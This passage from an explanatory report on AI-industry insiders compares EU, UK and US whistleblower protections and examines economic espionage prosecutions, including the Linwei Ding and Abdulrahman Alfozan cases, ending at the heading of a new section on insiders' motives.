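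The directive protects far more people than California's SB 53 does. Contractors, shareholders, board members, unpaid trainees, former employees and job applicants can qualify, as long as they learned of the breach through work. People who work for a developer's contractors and suppliers can also qualify, which should include an outside evaluator employed by a separate testing organisation. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation over the insider's report.

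The insider needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive covers, such as product safety, privacy or network security. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. The insider can also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. The directive does not cover a danger that involves no such breach.

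The three steps are a report inside the organisation, a report to an authority, and disclosure to the public. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the insider what they have done or plan to do. Authorities must also acknowledge a report within seven days and have three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

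An insider may go straight to a regulator, although governments must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach and the insider sees no risk of retaliation. Leaving the choice to the insider is sensible, because an engineer who believes that the chief executive ordered a cover-up should not have to warn the chief executive's staff before telling a regulator.

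### When Article 15 protects going public

Article 15 protects an insider who makes a public disclosure if any one of these conditions holds:

- The insider reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- The insider has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
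- The insider has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring a risk of retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively because of the particular circumstances of the case. The directive's examples are that someone may conceal or destroy evidence, or that the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer or involved in the breach.

An insider who complains only to the company, waits three months and then calls a journalist does not meet the first condition, because no authority has had a chance to act.

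The second condition suits some AI dangers well. Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a model that its own testers found could help someone make a pathogen, and the release would breach EU law. The damage would be irreversible, so an employee would have a good argument for telling a newspaper immediately. Her argument would be much weaker if the company had only filed its technical documentation late.

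To meet the third condition, the insider needs more than a general distrust of regulators and has to point to something specific to the case, such as a manager who has started deleting logs.

Article 15 lets countries keep more generous national rules that protect people who go directly to the press.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

Under Article 21, an insider who follows these rules has not breached any duty of confidentiality and incurs no liability "of any kind" for the disclosure, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection expressly covers trade secrets, and employers cannot remove it by contract.

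Under the necessity test, an insider can be liable for disclosing more than she needs to. If she sends the training code along with a test log that proves her point by itself, Article 21 probably protects her only for the log, and the company could sue her over the code. She has some room for error, because she needs only reasonable grounds to think the material necessary. An engineer should be protected if he includes a page of settings because he honestly and reasonably thinks the log makes no sense without it.

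Under the directive, an insider is also not liable for copying a file that she could open in the course of her job, but prosecutors can still charge her if she committed a separate crime to get it, such as hacking a colleague's account. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use or disclose them only as far as necessary to follow up the report.

An older EU law, the Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943), provides a further defence. Under Article 5, courts must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. The article also covers disclosures made in exercising freedom of expression, those that workers need to make to their representatives, and those that protect another legitimate interest recognised by law.

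Misconduct and wrongdoing include more than illegal acts, so Article 5 could help an insider who exposes a reckless decision that broke no law. Unlike the American trade-secret immunity, it does not restrict who may receive the secret. But it only defeats the trade secret claim, and the company might still be able to fire the insider. Its protection also depends on the insider's purpose, unlike that of the Whistleblower Directive.

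The European Union's directive leaves national security to the member states, along with their laws on classified information. This rarely matters for AI companies now, because most of their secrets are commercial, and a company cannot make a file a state secret by marking it "confidential". It could matter for a developer that works for the armed forces. If a government classified the test results of a military model, an insider who disclosed them would face that country's secrecy laws without the directive's protection. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the insider might have no breach of that law to report.

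### The AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to Pingen (2026), *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the directive automatically covers such reports from 2 August 2026. Before then, an insider had to show that the breach also fell under an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

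This is valuable because the Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. An employee who sees managers ignore a serious danger can therefore often describe it as a failure to mitigate a systemic risk, which breaks the law. In the United States, the same conduct may be legal.

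One gap is that the EU AI Act does not apply to models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company might argue that this exempts an experimental model that only its own researchers use, even though insiders may first see dangerous behaviour in that kind of model.

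The other gap is that some member states may be slow to extend their whistleblower laws to the AI Act, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act applies directly in every member state, but the protections that Article 87 refers to exist mainly in national statutes. If a country's statute lists the EU laws it covers and the list doesn't include the AI Act, a dismissed employee may have to argue that Article 87 alone protects them.

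The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool for insiders in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, the tool is open to anyone "professionally connected" to a provider of such models, or of certain AI systems that the Office also supervises. Pingen's list of such people includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. People outside the EU can also use the tool, but doing so gives American employees no European protection against retaliation.

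The insider submits a report and any documents in an official EU language, without giving a name. The Office can then ask questions through the tool's secure inbox, and the insider can reply anonymously. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the insider's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI insiders, advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral source. It admits that it cannot check whether the protections work in practice.

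An insider who reports anonymously can still be identified from the documents she submits. If only four people at a company could open a certain test report, managers who see it among those documents can narrow the source to those four. Under the directive, an insider who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as one who gives her name when reporting.

The AI Office also runs two complaint channels that people might confuse with the whistleblower tool. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool does not take complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. The other channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. Neither is anonymous, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out. The whistleblower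 tool is the right channel for someone inside a frontier developer.

According to Pingen, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. The insider should hear about any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The Office can then demand documents from the developer, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about model security and independent evaluations. Nothing public connects those requests to a whistleblower, but an insider could make later requests much more specific by telling the Office about documents it doesn't know exist, such as a particular test report.

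An insider who reports to an EU body has the same protection as one who reports to a national authority, so it seems that an insider whom the AI Office ignores for three months could go public under Article 15. But the time limits in Article 15 refer to companies and national authorities, so a court might have to decide whether they also apply to EU bodies.

There are no good figures on how many people use the tool. *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, an article by AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications, found no published count as of early 2026. According to the article, the Commission's similar tool on competition in digital markets received 20 reports in 2024, and an older one on cartels and other antitrust breaches receives about 100 messages a year. If those numbers are right, the AI Office should probably expect dozens of reports a year, and fewer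 from people at frontier developers, who are a small share of those entitled to use the tool.

### Guja, Halet and freedom of expression

The Whistleblower Directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, can also protect other disclosures. The European Court of Human Rights decides cases under the Convention, and its leading case on whistleblowers is *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press office of Moldova's chief prosecutor. He lost his job after giving a newspaper two letters suggesting that a senior politician had tried to interfere in a case against police officers. The Court ruled that Moldova had violated his freedom of expression.

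In reaching that decision the Court used six criteria, which Voorhoof (2023), in *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection*, lists as follows:

1. whether the whistleblower had other channels for the disclosure;
2. whether the information was authentic;
3. whether the whistleblower acted in good faith;
4. the public interest in the information;
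5. the harm to the employer;
6. the severity of the punishment.

The European Court of Human Rights revisited all six in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), a firm that obtained favourable tax rulings for multinational companies. The judgment recounts that an auditor at the firm had copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents the day before he left in 2010, and later gave them to a journalist. When the media revealed some of the rulings in 2012, Halet contacted the same journalist and offered more documents. He handed over 14 tax returns and two covering letters. The journalist used some of them in a television programme in 2013, and an association of journalists put all 16 online in 2014 as part of the "Luxleaks" affair.

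PwC dismissed Halet. He signed a settlement that limited the firm's claim to one euro but let it register a €10 million mortgage on his assets. In 2016 a Luxembourg court convicted him of theft from his employer, breach of professional secrecy and other offences. It gave him a suspended nine-month prison sentence and a €1,000 fine. The Court of Appeal later dropped the prison sentence but kept the fine.

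In that appeal, Luxembourg's Attorney-General accepted that Halet had acted in good faith, that the documents were authentic, and that the tax arrangements of multinationals were a matter of public interest. But he argued that Halet's 16 documents added little, because the auditor's files had already shown how the system worked, and that Halet could have joined the debate without breaking professional secrecy. The Court of Appeal agreed that the public interest in the documents was too weak to outweigh the harm to PwC. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted this reasoning in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2021).

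Halet asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, and won by 12 votes to 5. The Grand Chamber held that the Luxembourg courts had defined the public interest too narrowly. Europe was already debating corporate tax, but a document can still contribute to an ongoing debate, and the majority thought Halet's contribution was essential.

The Grand Chamber also found that the Luxembourg courts had considered only one kind of harm, the damage to PwC. It added the theft of data, the breach of professional secrecy and the harm to PwC's clients. Even with these included, the judges found that the public interest outweighed the harm. They also considered Halet's punishment disproportionate. As ETUC's *Halet v Luxembourg (no. 21884/18)* summarises their reasoning, losing his job and being criminally convicted would deter other whistleblowers as well as Halet.

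The judgment refined the criteria in ways that matter beyond tax cases. The Court still prefers internal reports in principle, but it accepted Halet's decision to go straight to the media. PwC's conduct was legal and part of its normal, profitable business, so complaining to its compliance staff would have achieved nothing. A whistleblower who carefully checks the information can keep protection even if it later proves wrong.

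The Court also ranked three kinds of information by public interest. Information about unlawful conduct ranks highest, followed by information about lawful but reprehensible conduct, and then information that starts a debate about whether something harms the public. All three can justify a disclosure, but a disclosure of lower-ranked information can do less harm before it loses protection.

A frontier developer's decision to release a model that its own testers consider dangerous could fit the middle category even if no law forbids it. Halet's case would help an employee who reveals that decision to a journalist, but not one who posts the model's weights online, and it might well count against the second employee. The Grand Chamber's wider view of harm lets courts consider damage to people outside the company, so if an employee publishes model weights or weapon instructions, courts can count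 the harm strangers might do with them against the employee.

Protection under the Convention is slow and uncertain. The Court gave no general definition of a whistleblower and weighs each case on its facts, so an insider cannot know in advance whether it will protect them. The Convention binds states, not companies, so an insider normally has to lose in the national courts before going to Strasbourg. Halet's legal battle lasted more than ten years, according to Andreadakis and Kafteranis's *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023). Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argues that the judgment still fell short for whistleblowers. The judgment is most useful as an argument in national courts, which are supposed to apply the Convention from the start.

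### Britain's tiers

The British Act protects workers, including agency staff and many contractors, though usually not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and likely dangers to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger involves nothing illegal. The Whistleblower Directive and most American laws don't protect warnings about lawful dangers.

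The conditions get stricter as the information travels further from the employer:

- **The employer or a lawyer.** A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable belief described above. A worker can also tell a lawyer in order to get legal advice.
- **A prescribed person.** This is a regulator or other body that the government has listed for particular subjects. The worker must also reasonably believe that the subject falls within that body's list and that the allegation is substantially true.
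- **Anyone else, including the press.** The worker must reasonably believe the allegation to be substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. One further condition has to hold: the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person, fears punishment for telling them, or, where no prescribed person exists, fears that the employer will hide or destroy the evidence.
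- **Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious.** The worker does not have to have told anyone first or meet any of those further conditions. The other requirements of the press tier still apply, and a tribunal looks closely at whom the worker chose to tell.

A contract term that tries to prevent a protected disclosure is void. A worker who is punished or dismissed for making one can claim compensation, with no upper limit. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as one that breaks the Official Secrets Act.

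The weak point for AI insiders is the tier for prescribed persons. As of 2025, the government's list named no body to receive reports about the safety of AI models in general, and it did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The Information Commissioner can receive reports about misuse of personal data, and the Health and Safety Executive can receive reports about some risks to the public from people's work. A lawyer might stretch that second description to cover a dangerous model, but the Executive's inspectors know more about physical hazards at work than about neural networks. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for subjects that appear elsewhere on it.

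Because the AI Security Institute is not on the list, a DeepMind researcher who tells it about a dangerous model has to meet the same conditions as one who tells a newspaper. She would find it easier to show that she acted reasonably, because the Institute employs people who can understand the danger and keep it confidential. But she should not have to meet the conditions for going to the press to talk to the government's own experts. The government could fix this by adding the Institute to the list.

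### The same disclosure in three cities

Suppose a tester discovers that her company released a powerful model without a safety evaluation that the law required. She tells her manager and the most suitable authority, and six months later nobody has acted. She then gives a newspaper a two-page record of the missing evaluation, with the code removed.

In Paris, Article 15 should protect her because she went to an authority first and it missed its deadline. The company could not successfully sue her for disclosing the trade secrets in those two pages if she reasonably thought they were necessary to show the breach.

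She would probably be protected in London too, because she told her employer first, she gained nothing from the disclosure, and the record is short and concerns a serious matter. A tribunal would still have to agree that going to the newspaper was reasonable.

In San Francisco, her report to the California Attorney General is protected, but her company may be free to fire her for telling the newspaper and to sue her over the trade secrets.

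If the company in Paris fired her and she went to court, she would have to prove only that she made the disclosure and lost her job. The court would then presume retaliation, and the company would have to prove that it had a good reason to fire her. In California, an employee first has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, even if she reported only to the Attorney General.

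## When does taking AI secrets for another country count as espionage?

An engineer who steals an AI company's secrets to start a business abroad commits a crime under American law, but it may not be espionage. Section 1832 of the federal criminal code covers ordinary theft of trade secrets, and section 1831 covers economic espionage.

Taking AI secrets counts as espionage when the person intends or expects it to benefit a foreign government, which can be very hard to prove. Prosecutors failed to prove it in 2026 against an engineer who had copied more than a thousand of Google's files and later applied to a Chinese government programme for technology talent.

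### Two American offences and a British one

The table sets the two American offences beside the closest British one, in section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023*.

| | Theft of trade secrets (US, section 1832) | Economic espionage (US, section 1831) | Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets (UK, section 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Stealing a trade secret, copying or sending it without permission, or possessing it while knowing that it is stolen | The same | Obtaining, copying, recording, keeping or disclosing a trade secret without authority, or giving someone access to it |
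| Benefit | Economic benefit to anyone except the owner | Any benefit to a foreign government, or to its instrumentality or agent | None needed if the person acts for a foreign power; otherwise an intended benefit to one |
| State of mind | Intends the benefit, and intends or knows that the owner will suffer harm | Intends or knows that the foreign government will benefit | Knows or ought to know that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to benefit a foreign power or knows or ought to know that they are acting for one |
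| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years | 14 years |

The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, lists the foreign benefit first among the things prosecutors must prove. They don't have to prove that anyone made money or that the owner lost any. An engineer who gave model weights to a foreign ministry without payment, because he believed in its cause, could therefore be guilty of economic espionage.

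A "foreign instrumentality" is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state university or a state-owned company can qualify, but a private start-up does not qualify just because it is Chinese. Prosecutors can fail even when the state's involvement is plain. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and gave up the right to bring the charges again.

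The word "espionage" in the title of section 1831 is misleading, because an engineer can commit the offence without taking orders from an official or delivering any files. Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, had sought partnerships and funding from Chinese government bodies and universities, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage. He argued on appeal that the offence requires a foreign government to have coordinated it, but the Second Circuit held that section 1831 has no such requirement (*United States v. Zheng*, 2024, Midpage).

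Section 1831 does not distinguish between allies and enemies either. An engineer who steals chip designs to win a contract from the French government is in the same legal position as one who steals them to win a contract from the Chinese government.

The British offence would apply to a researcher at Google DeepMind in London. It is broader than section 1831 in what prosecutors have to prove about her state of mind. If she copies secrets with a foreign state's money, British prosecutors only have to prove that she ought to have known from the circumstances where the money came from, while American prosecutors have to prove intent or knowledge. The British Act is narrower in its definition of a foreign power, which covers governments, their agencies and ruling parties but does not mention state-owned companies.

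The British definition of a trade secret is also looser than the American one. Information can qualify if someone "could reasonably be expected" to protect it, even if nobody did. If a developer left a valuable training recipe on an unlocked server, American law might no longer protect it, but the British offence could still apply.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to the material he later took. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Such documents could save a rival a lot of work, but they don't show whether a model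 is dangerous. His lawyers argued that prosecutors had not proved his intentions, not that he wanted to warn anybody.

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that a former Google engineer had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The Justice Department said a little over 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets.

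The order of events mattered more than the number of pages. Most of the dates below come from the indictment, which gives the prosecution's account.

| Date | Google's files | Chinese companies | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding starts uploading files to his personal account | – | – |
| June 2022 | Uploads continue at intervals | Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offers him the post of chief technology officer | – |
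| October 2022 to March 2023 | Uploads continue at intervals | Ding stays in China and meets investors on Rongshu's behalf | – |
| April and May 2023 | Uploads end | Ding sets up his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai | – |
| September and October 2023 | – | – | First evidence that Ding means to work with state-controlled bodies |
| November 2023 | – | Ding pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | His slides cite national policies that encourage AI |
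| December 2023 | Ding downloads the files to his own computer | Ding prepares to leave Google | Ding applies to a talent programme in Shanghai; a company memo plans sales to government agencies and universities |

Ding also hid what he was doing. According to the indictment, he didn't tell Google about either company, and a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. In December 2023 Google noticed some new uploads and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier files. Hiding all this is good evidence that he knew he was doing wrong, but it doesn't help much in showing whom he was doing it for, because a man stealing only for himself would have hidden it too.

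### The verdict and the acquittal

The indictment sorted the trade secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each, for a total of fourteen counts.

Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges before trial. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in 2025, ruling that section 1831 did not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft or received the secrets. He also read "benefit" broadly, to include reputational, strategic or tactical benefits. But according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he doubted much of the prosecution's case. He found the memo about selling services to public universities and city governments sufficient for the charges to proceed, but thought the arguments that Ding knew about China's AI policies and hoped to advance them were weaker.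 Chhabria thought Ding might simply have wanted to make money from an opportunity that the Chinese government was offering.

He insisted that prosecutors show a benefit to China's government, not just to China as a country. Any successful company in Shanghai adds jobs and expertise to the Chinese economy, which may well please the government. If that counted as benefiting the government, almost anyone who stole secrets to found a Chinese company would be an economic spy.

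The trial lasted eleven days, and on 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. In the Justice Department's press release, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

In June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, which required him to conclude that no rational jury could have found a foreign purpose beyond reasonable doubt.

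The main problem with the prosecution's case was timing. Prosecutors dated Ding's theft to between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of plans involving the Chinese government came from the following autumn. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that by April 2023 Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The trial produced no evidence that his Chinese colleagues belonged to the government, or that he meant to give officials any trade secrets.

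At a hearing covered by Courthouse News, prosecutors had answered that Ding planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese state, and that his actions in the autumn showed what he had wanted all along. They also argued that downloading the files in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that Ding committed another one in December. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences".

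Chhabria was right to acquit. Prosecutors correctly argued that later conduct can reveal an earlier plan, since thieves rarely write down their purpose at the start, but the evidence from before the autumn fits a simpler explanation at least as well as it fits espionage. In that explanation, Ding copied the files to help his own career, and more than a year later, when he had a company that needed money and customers, he noticed that the government might provide both.

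Ding's incompetence also helped him. Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, quotes the judge's phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, also say that ineptitude can undermine proof of a foreign purpose. This makes some sense, because a man who had set out in 2022 to build a supercomputer for the Chinese government would probably have spoken to it before the end of 2023.

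The acquittal is narrow because it depended mainly on when Ding formed his plan to work with state bodies. The 2025 ruling suggests that such a plan can count if the thief already has it when he steals, so the acquittal would do little to help an engineer who wrote to a ministry before copying the files. Prosecutors could also charge a similar defendant with possessing stolen secrets at the later date, after he had formed the plan, and make that argument clearly to the jury. The same approach could work under Britain's offence, which covers anyone who "retains" a trade secret.

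### The sentence, the sanctions and the appeal

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). The defence wanted three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months minus one day, above the standard range of zero to six months reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He also ordered two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Although Chhabria had cleared Ding of espionage, Mint quotes him calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

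The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported on 19 October. Sanctions are a government decision rather than a criminal verdict, so they don't undo the acquittal. Ding is appealing against his conviction. Prosecutors could also appeal against the acquittal, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the standard they would have to meet as demanding. If they won, the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict.

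### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the OpenAI recordings

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using an electronic device to intercept oral communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

Prosecutors have accused Alfozan of secretly recording his employer, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. To convict him, they don't have to prove that he wanted to help Saudi Arabia, that anyone else received the recordings, or that the recordings contain trade secrets. Their court filings also suggest that he had a foreign purpose, but by late November they had not charged him with economic espionage or with acting as a foreign agent.

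Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid a recorder in a conference room where OpenAI's leaders met one another and briefed government officials. OpenAI's security staff found it on 30 September. The company recovered no files from the device, according to the criminal complaint, but prosecutors said in November that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's laptop. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a report in the Financial Times, puts the recordings at more than 160 hours, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also say he photographed a confidential document about a deal with another company.

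OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If that is right, he did not take what would help a rival most. But senior staff meetings can cover research plans and unreleased results, and prosecutors say many of the recordings may contain trade secrets.

The alleged Saudi contacts fall into two groups, the first of which concerns a job. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. According to the Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*, the royal wrote in May that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100". But he said he would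 not leave before his OpenAI stock vested.

The second group concerns OpenAI's dealings with the Saudi state. Prosecutors say that in August and September Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister. They also say he used an internal OpenAI tool to look for details of the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company.

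Alfozan's lawyers say the government has shown no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intent. His lawyer William Pernik has said the allegations are out of character and that Alfozan had booked his flight to Saudi Arabia in advance. Pernik also asked people not to make assumptions about Alfozan because he is Saudi.

The messages about a job are weak evidence of espionage. Companies and governments everywhere try to recruit AI engineers, and waiting for stock to vest before moving home is normal for a well-paid employee. The searches for internal information are more worrying, because Saudi negotiators would have wanted that information. Even so, Alfozan had hosted a round table that the minister attended, so he may have had social or professional reasons to be curious.

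The most damaging allegation for the defence may be that he catalogued the recordings afterwards. Prosecutors say he made transcripts with AI, sorted them by date and renamed the files according to their contents, according to UA.News' *Прокурори США пов'язують ексспівробітника OpenAI з владою Саудівської Аравії*, which summarises Engadget's coverage. Someone only testing a home-made gadget would not need to catalogue dozens of meetings. If the allegation is true, he probably wanted the information, but it doesn't show that he wanted it for Saudi Arabia.

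The public accounts of the filings mention no message in which a Saudi official asked for a recording or Alfozan sent one. If prosecutors found such a message from September, they would avoid the timing problem that defeated the case against Ding, because the contacts with the ministry and the alleged recordings happened in the same weeks. The recipient would also be easier to explain to a jury, since a ministry, unlike a private start-up, is part of the government.

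A magistrate judge kept Alfozan in custody in October. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail and promised not to issue him travel documents, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. His lawyers asked again in November for bail of $1 million. The case is now before Chhabria, who doubted that Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

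### Xuechen Li and a rival across town

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a California federal court in August 2025. It claimed that he had copied confidential material about Grok, its chatbot, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. Judges issue such orders to prevent harm while a case continues, so the order did not establish that xAI's account was true.

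Even if xAI proved everything it alleged, Li would not have committed economic espionage, because OpenAI is an American company. If he had taken the same files to a Saudi ministry, he could have faced fifteen years in prison. Yet xAI might well prefer that the ministry have the files, since OpenAI competes directly with xAI for customers. The espionage charge, which Congress created because it was worried about foreign governments, is therefore a poor measure of the damage to the company.

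The engineer Xuechen Li was accused of taking AI secrets, which xAI said were going to OpenAI. Someone who heard only Li's name and the accusation might assume they were going to China, so the case also shows the risk of guessing the destination.

### What would prove a foreign purpose?

The best evidence that someone took secrets for another country is that an official asked for them, received them, or paid for them. Prosecutors had no such evidence against Ding, and have publicly described none against Alfozan. An application for state money or a plan to sell to state bodies is weaker evidence, because ordinary businesses do both, and its strength depends on timing. If an engineer applies for a government grant in March, promising to reproduce his employer's system, and copies the system in April, a jury could reasonably connect the two. If he first hears of the grant in November, after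 copying the system in April, a jury would mostly be guessing at a connection.

General enthusiasm for a country is weak evidence of espionage. Ding said in his talent-programme application that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. Founders who want public money make similar claims in every country, and his may not have been sincere.

Prosecutors don't always need to prove that a theft was espionage. Ordinary trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison on each count, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* points out that the same conduct can also break laws on computer fraud, stolen property and wire fraud. Prosecutors can use these charges when they have strong evidence that someone took secrets but little evidence that the person meant to help a foreign government.

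### Nationality as evidence

An accused person's nationality is a poor substitute for missing evidence. If 1,000 people from one country work at American AI developers and one of them is spying for its government (both figures are invented), nationality alone implies only a one in 1,000 chance that a particular one of them is the spy.

Now suppose that the spy is in touch with officials at home, and so are 100 of the innocent employees. Learning that an employee has such contacts raises the chance that he is the spy tenfold, to about one in 100, which is still far from proof. Emigrants have relatives, old classmates and job offers in the countries they came from, and some of those relatives and classmates work for the government. Such contacts may be ordinary for an engineer from Riyadh, so they are weaker evidence against him than against an engineer from Ohio, for whom they would be strange.

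Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, had helped form a group of Saudi professionals who advised companies at home, and had spoken publicly about wanting to return to Saudi Arabia one day. He would probably know Saudi officials whether or not he was spying. But being Saudi does not explain evidence that he recorded and catalogued confidential meetings.

American prosecutors have made mistakes in such cases before. They charged Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, with deceiving NASA about his links with a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him in 2021 after finding no evidence of a scheme to defraud the agency. In Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*, his lawyer said that the FBI had been ordered to look for Chinese economic espionage and had "concocted a crime where one did not exist". The lawyer was not neutral, but the judge's finding supports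 at least his second claim.

Chhabria had a similar worry about Ding's prosecution. At a hearing in April 2025, he said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Chhabria rejected Ding's later claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. The judge's suspicion may have been right, but Ding had stolen from his employer, and an unbiased prosecutor would have had good reason to charge him with theft.

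Defenders of closer scrutiny can reply that foreign governments concentrate on their own emigrants. China's talent programmes offer money to people who bring expertise home, and a government can pressure relatives who still live there. So nationality may help predict whom a foreign government will approach. It doesn't show how that person responded, and many will refuse the approach or report it.

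Ties abroad are more relevant to bail. A court has to decide whether a defendant will flee, and it can fairly consider family in Riyadh and a one-way ticket. But detaining someone for that reason is not evidence that he was spying. Chhabria let Ding stay free until sentencing even after a jury had convicted him of economic espionage, because he did not consider Ding a flight risk.

Suspicion based on nationality can also silence people with something important to report. Two safety testers, one born in Ohio and the other in Shanghai, might each want to copy the same test log to show the California Attorney General that their company is hiding a danger. The tester from Shanghai, who calls her parents every week, may decide not to copy it if she expects people to call her a spy.

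## Does the insider's motive matter?

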